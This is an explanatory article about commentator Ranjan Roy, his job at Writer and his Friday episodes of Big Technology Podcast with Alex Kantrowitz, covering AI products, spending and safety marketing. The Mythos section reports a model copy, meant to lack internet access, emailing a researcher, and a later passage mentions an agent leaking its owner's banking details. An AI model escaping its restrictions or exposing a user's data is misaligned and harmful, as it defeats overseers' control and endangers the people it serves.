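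Roy's predictions for shopping have become a little more cautious. In 2024 he told the Retail Innovation Conference & Expo that "one day soon" every word a shopper reads would be tailored to them. A year later he still expected a lot of personalisation, and thought people would buy things like toilet paper by talking to a chatbot or voice assistant. But he thought they would keep browsing for pleasure, which he called "an innate human trait".

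He was still at Writer in April 2026, and there is no sign that he has left since.

### His interest in AI

Roy's job helps him comment on AI every week because he sees what happens after a company buys the software, including the projects that fail. He was also a customer for about three years before he started selling it. But his living depends on companies buying generative AI. He may have shares or options in Writer, as employees of start-ups often do, though this is not public. Writer also competes for business customers with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose products are often in technology news.

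There is no evidence that the job has changed his opinions. He was already enthusiastic about generative AI in the summer of 2022, when, as he remembers it, "no one cared about this", so it is more likely that Writer hired him for his views than that the job shaped them. A more realistic concern is that he mostly meets retailers interested in buying AI, who may not be typical.

The notes for a November 2024 episode of Big Technology Podcast introduced Roy as "Ranjan Roy from Margins" and listed Writer's $200 million fundraising as a topic. They did not mention that he was then at Adore Me, one of Writer's customers, though he may have explained this during the discussion.

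Someone on the show probably named Writer as Roy's employer on 10 April 2026. An automated summary of that day's episode by StationLM, a podcast-analysis service, describes Writer as the "Company where Ron John Roy works", and the misspelling suggests that the software worked from the audio.

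## The Friday news show with Alex Kantrowitz, since 2022

Alex Kantrowitz left his job as a technology reporter at BuzzFeed in 2020 to start a newsletter, Big Technology, and added a podcast that August. Kantrowitz (2020) wrote in *Introducing the Big Technology Podcast* that people in the industry were rarely candid in public and that he wanted "to bring what's said in private out into the open". His first guests were the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, the journalist Casey Newton and Tim Bray, a former Amazon vice president.

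Most of the midweek episodes are interviews. On Fridays, Kantrowitz and Roy discuss the week's news for about an hour, in what Kantrowitz calls their "traditional cool headed and nuanced format".

The first Friday edition seems to have been "The Fed's PR Blitz, SBF And The Media". It probably dates from late 2022, since SBF is Sam Bankman-Fried, who gave a string of interviews after his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November. It was certainly out by 13 January 2023, when Roy joined Big Technology Podcast for "another" Friday edition. Neither man seems to have explained publicly how they teamed up.

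In the early months a third person often joined them. Meghana Dhar, a former Snap and Instagram executive, and Sharon Waxman, who runs the Hollywood news site The Wrap, came on in February 2023. Guests that May included Semafor editor-in-chief Ben Smith, Brian McCullough of the Techmeme Ride Home podcast and John Herrman of *New York* magazine. By late summer the usual line-up was just Kantrowitz and Roy, who appeared on seven of the nine Fridays from 11 August to 6 October.

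When Roy is away, Kantrowitz finds a substitute. Deirdre Bosa of CNBC and Alex Heath of The Verge filled in during different weeks in spring 2024, and Liz Hoffman of Semafor did so at the start of April 2026.

Roy is still Kantrowitz's regular partner on the Friday show, and appeared every week from 9 October to 6 November 2026. The show notes still list him as "Ranjan Roy from Margins", and Kantrowitz introduces him the same way on air, although the newsletter's last known issue came out in March 2023. Roy mentions his job at Writer when it is relevant.

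### The Silicon Valley Bank episode

On Thursday 9 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's shares fell 60% during the day and another 22% after the market closed. That evening, Kantrowitz (2023) wrote in *Silicon Valley Bank and Plenty More… On Big Technology Podcast* about a "run" on the bank, "or something like that".

The next morning he and Roy dropped their usual list of topics and spent the whole Friday episode on the bank. Dan Primack, the business editor of Axios, joined them, and they talked for 41 minutes about what had gone wrong and what would happen next. At the time, a sale to another bank still looked possible.

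Roy recalled in Margins that about 15 minutes after they finished, they learned that the bank had gone into receivership, in which a regulator takes over a failed bank and uses its assets to repay depositors. *Silicon Valley Bank just sucked all the oxygen out of SXSW* (Robison, 2023) reports that the news also reached South by Southwest, the technology and culture festival in Austin that Roy attended that weekend.

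Kantrowitz published the episode anyway, but warned listeners in the notes to Big Technology Podcast's *Silicon Valley Bank Collapses* (2023) that the three had recorded it just before the government stepped in. That seems reasonable, because the causes of the collapse had not changed in 15 minutes, though anyone with money in the bank needed more recent information.

Roy then had the same problem with his essay, which he had almost finished on Sunday when the government announced the rescue of depositors. He started again and ended the new version with a passage from *The Lords of Easy Money*, Christopher Leonard's book about the Federal Reserve. That October, he and Kantrowitz interviewed Leonard for a special episode on whether the Fed's rapid interest rate rises could cause a financial crisis.

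### How AI took over

In late January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, only one of the eight topics on the Friday edition was about AI: BuzzFeed's plan to use it to create content. The others included Tesla's share price, Donald Trump's return to Facebook and a Senate hearing about Ticketmaster.

On 30 August 2024, six of the nine topics on Big Technology Podcast were about AI, or seven counting the results of Nvidia, which makes chips used for AI. The other two were about the arrest of Telegram's founder. On 6 November 2026, eight of the ten topics were about AI. The other two were a tribute to Kantrowitz's temporary red chair and a comparison of polls with prediction markets.

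Single episodes are a rough measure, since AI already accounted for two of the six topics on 13 January 2023, and the pair still discussed what they called "the great Food Slop debate" in October 2026. But AI had also spread into their other subjects, and by November 2026 they were discussing the midterm elections and the stock market largely in terms of what these meant for AI.

### Better models or better products

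Roy and Kantrowitz have argued for years about whether AI advances more through better models or better products. The model is the trained system that produces text, code or pictures, and the product is everything around it, such as the app and its connections to a company's files. In November 2024, one topic on Big Technology Podcast was "Is the application really what matters?" About a year later, the topic list for the episode *OpenAI’s 2026 Priority, Disney’s AI Play, Datacenter Buildout Trouble* included "Alex is on team product?", which suggests that Kantrowitz didn't usually take the product side.

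Roy thinks products matter more than models. In the Friday edition of 10 April 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos Dilemma, Violence Against AI, Tokenmaxxing at Meta*, he said that products had driven the past year's progress and that it had "been a while" since a new model had excited him. He was especially keen on the "harness", the software that gives a model its tools and data, controls what it does and feeds the results back to it. He said he had been "fired up" about building one at Writer since the previous July.

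His evidence was a new Stanford study of a "meta-harness", a system that uses AI to improve the harness itself. As Roy described it, changing the harness around a fixed model could make a sixfold difference to its performance on the same test. Kantrowitz understood the idea but hated the word and vowed never to endorse it. Some of his listeners have adopted it anyway and call themselves the Harness Hive.

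The study is good evidence that the harness matters. But if the researchers kept the model fixed, they could not show that the model matters less. They would also have needed to test better and worse models and compare the two effects.

OpenAI's decision to close Sora, its video generator, shows how hard it is to separate products from models. In Big Technology Podcast's *Why OpenAI Killed Sora, Did Apple Just Save Siri?, Meta’s Big Loss* (2026), from late March, Roy was surprised that OpenAI was giving up on video completely, because the retail marketers he talked to every day still wanted it. Kantrowitz, who had just interviewed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, explained that Sora used a different kind of model from the GPT series and that OpenAI was finding it hard to develop both. Roy was impressed and called the decision "real focus".

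By then, OpenAI and Anthropic were both building agents that could use a person's computer to do work. Roy said he had predicted this around October 2025, after seeing Writer's software take files from one system, work on them and send the result to another. "I'm going to take the win on this one," he said. He added that smaller companies, including Writer, were also competing for this market, and admitted that he was "self interested" in saying so.

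Kantrowitz pointed out that many of those companies ran on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, so those two labs would make money whoever won. Roy replied that Writer had its own models and that Intercom, a customer service company, had just trained one. He expected more companies to train or customise models instead of paying to use someone else's. Kantrowitz was sceptical but offered to "eat crow" if he was wrong.

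Later news discussed on the show gives Roy some support. On 9 October 2026, he and Kantrowitz discussed Meta and Microsoft cutting back their plans to use Anthropic's Claude, and whether standard models were now good enough. If they are, the product around the model matters more. Roy's complaint about the lack of exciting models looks weaker, because he made it the week Anthropic announced Mythos.

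Roy also thought that OpenAI was wrong to chase Anthropic's business customers. Earlier in March, Kantrowitz told Big Technology Podcast listeners that OpenAI was finally going to focus, as the two had long urged, and Roy joked that everyone had been listening to them. He was much less happy once he saw that the focus was business customers. OpenAI had 800 million users and could sell advertising to them, and he thought it was too late to switch. He conceded that fashions change quickly. A year and a half earlier, he said, people had been leaving Anthropic "for dead", and he and Kantrowitz had joked about abandoning Claude for Google's Gemini.

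Kantrowitz questioned whether the two markets were separate. An agent that argues with your health insurer is for consumers, but it uses the same technology as one that does office work. Roy "fully agreed", though he still doubted that OpenAI could build a large advertising business while doing everything else.

Events have partly supported Roy's position. In June, Big Technology Podcast had an economist from the payments company Ramp on to explain why Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI among businesses, which fits Roy's view that OpenAI was late. But OpenAI had also missed its revenue and user targets, so relying on consumers was risky too. Roy was still arguing for consumer AI when he and Kantrowitz discussed those misses on 1 May.

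Roy is fairly careful with AI agents himself. Every day at 7 p.m., one sends him a list of emails he has not answered, with a suggested reply to each based on his old messages. In March he had not yet let it send any replies, though he expected to trust it more as he saw more of its work. Kantrowitz said this explained why Roy's emails always arrived at about 7:10. Seven months later they discussed an agent that had leaked its owner's banking details, so Roy was probably right to keep sending the emails himself.

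### Will the spending pay off?

In May 2023, McCullough came on the Friday edition to discuss OpenAI's "massive losses" and whether generative AI had a business model problem. In July 2024 the topic was Goldman Sachs's doubts about AI spending. In October 2025, Big Technology Podcast covered what would happen to the economy if OpenAI's $1 trillion of planned infrastructure did not pay off.

In spring 2026, Roy thought the demand for AI was real but distrusted the way companies reported it.

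In March, for example, Kantrowitz mentioned that ChatGPT's advertising business had an annualised run rate of $100 million, a projection of sales over a short period to a full year. "Oh that one killed me," Roy said. The ads had been running for only six weeks, so he estimated the money received at $9 million or $10 million. His guess was reasonable, since six weeks at a steady $100 million a year would bring in about $11.5 million, and less if sales had started slowly. He asked reporters not to use such figures until there was a meaningful trend. Kantrowitz promised to keep using them on the show to annoy him.

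On 10 April they discussed data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. Somebody had fired more than a dozen bullets at an Indianapolis councillor's house and left a note reading "no data centers". Kantrowitz had also seen reports that perhaps half of the data centres due that year would not be finished on time. Roy expected more delays and cancellations, which he blamed on the war with Iran, other political conflicts and resource shortages. He treated these problems as separate from the demand for computing.

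This distinction is useful because a cancelled data centre does not prove that customers have lost interest. It also makes Roy's view harder to test, since anyone can blame a shortage. A better test would be whether companies with spare capacity can still sell it. Pichai's October interview with Kantrowitz supports Roy on this point. Pichai said Google was short of computing power, with demand stretching into 2027, and was giving up some cloud revenue to keep its researchers supplied, though he has an interest in describing Google's products as sold out.

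Roy also expected AI to be a major issue in the November midterms. He thought it made "a pretty good villain" because the industry's leaders kept telling people that half of all jobs would disappear while a few people became extremely rich. AI did become a major issue, and after the Democrats won, Kantrowitz released an emergency episode about voters turning against data centres and how far the new Congress could slow their construction.

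Other news has been less encouraging for those funding AI. In late May, Roy and Kantrowitz discussed companies rethinking their AI budgets after their use of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and providers charge for, grew out of control. By one estimate, only 18% of tokens went toward work that was eventually released. In October, Meta's shares fell on worries about its borrowing, and OpenAI's valuation fell because investors felt they had already put in enough money. The Friday episode on 6 November was titled "AI Stockpocalypse".

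Anthropic published its S-1 that October. Roy, who had critiqued DoorDash's S-1 six years earlier, discussed it on the show on 30 October. The filing revealed very fast revenue growth and very large commitments to pay for computing. Falling share prices show that investors are nervous, but not whether the revenue will eventually cover the cost.

### How far to trust AI companies on safety

Roy is most suspicious when a company warns that its own product is dangerous. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company would not release it to the public. Instead, it started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, access to the model so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems.

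Roy set out his "grand theory" three days later, in *Anthropic’s Mythos Dilemma, Violence Against AI, Tokenmaxxing at Meta*. He had reconstructed the announcement minute by minute. Anthropic announced the model at 2:06 p.m. and had published its long technical report by 2:15. At 2:32 Sam Bowman, one of its researchers, posted a thread of about 20 messages. In one, Bowman said he was eating a sandwich in a park when he got an email from a copy of Mythos that was not supposed to have internet access.

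The story was only a footnote in the report, but within an hour it was all over the news, and Roy's friends were soon telling it to him. He concluded that Anthropic had prepared the thread and briefed reporters in advance because it wanted people to remember the sandwich. He had also heard that Anthropic and OpenAI were in a "death race" to go public first, and a frighteningly powerful model would help Anthropic win. He argued that if Mythos was really that dangerous, the company should stop raising money and "take a breather".

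Kantrowitz agreed that the launch was self-promotional, but asked what Anthropic should have done instead. He argued that releasing the model would have been reckless if the warnings were true, and that testing it in secret would hardly have been better. He thought limited access was a responsible compromise. He also doubted that so many large companies would lend their names to an ordinary model. Roy answered that all of those companies wanted AI to succeed.

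They also discussed a Tom's Hardware article that called Mythos "a sales pitch". Anthropic had claimed thousands of severe flaws, but people had checked only 198 of the reports by hand. They confirmed about 90% of those, and the company assumed that the rest were similar. That is reasonable in principle, and if Anthropic chose the 198 at random, the 90% should be accurate to within about four percentage points. The article's better objection is that some of the flaws were in old software or would be very hard to exploit, and that Mythos could not get past Linux's other defences to use the flaws it found there.

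Kantrowitz then wondered whether they both had "AI derangement syndrome". He said sceptics ask so often what happens if AI doesn't work that they forget to ask what happens if it does. Roy accepted that the sandwich story could be true, but disliked having to "struggle to recognize that".

Kantrowitz theorized that AI companies would increasingly keep their best models for their own products. Roy quite liked the theory, saying he had never understood why people sell investment advice, because anyone whose advice was good enough could use it themselves. But he asked why, in that case, Anthropic would share Mythos with Google and the others. Kantrowitz replied that they were getting it to test, not to sell, and Roy thought that was fair.

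By the end, Kantrowitz had concluded that Mythos was better than its predecessors but less earth-shattering than Anthropic claimed. Roy credited Anthropic with a year of impressive work and called the launch "genius", but he still had trouble believing that Mythos was as important or as dangerous as advertised.

His timeline is good evidence of a publicity campaign, which Kantrowitz never disputed. It is not evidence of how capable the model was, since a company with a real breakthrough would also prepare its announcement. Roy had a stronger argument when he complained that outsiders could not check the claims.

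He was right about the share sale too, as Anthropic had filed to go public by the start of June. He was too sceptical about the model itself. A week later, the list of topics included "Mythos seems real btw", though it was unclear which of them had changed his mind. By 8 May they were discussing the model's value for cybersecurity, and in June the government ordered Anthropic to recall Mythos and a related model, Fable.

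OpenAI handled its own next model, codenamed Spud, differently. Roy and Kantrowitz had joked that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would call it the most dangerous thing in human history and release it to Americans within 24 hours. OpenAI released it within two weeks, as GPT-5.5, but Altman was unusually modest about it. According to *Apple After Tim Cook, OpenAI’s New Mojo, Meta’s Internal Tracking Escapade*, he had changed his Twitter biography to "AI is cool, I guess".

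On 5 June, the Friday edition covered another warning from Anthropic, that AI might soon be able to improve itself. The next topic listed was "Is that marketing?"
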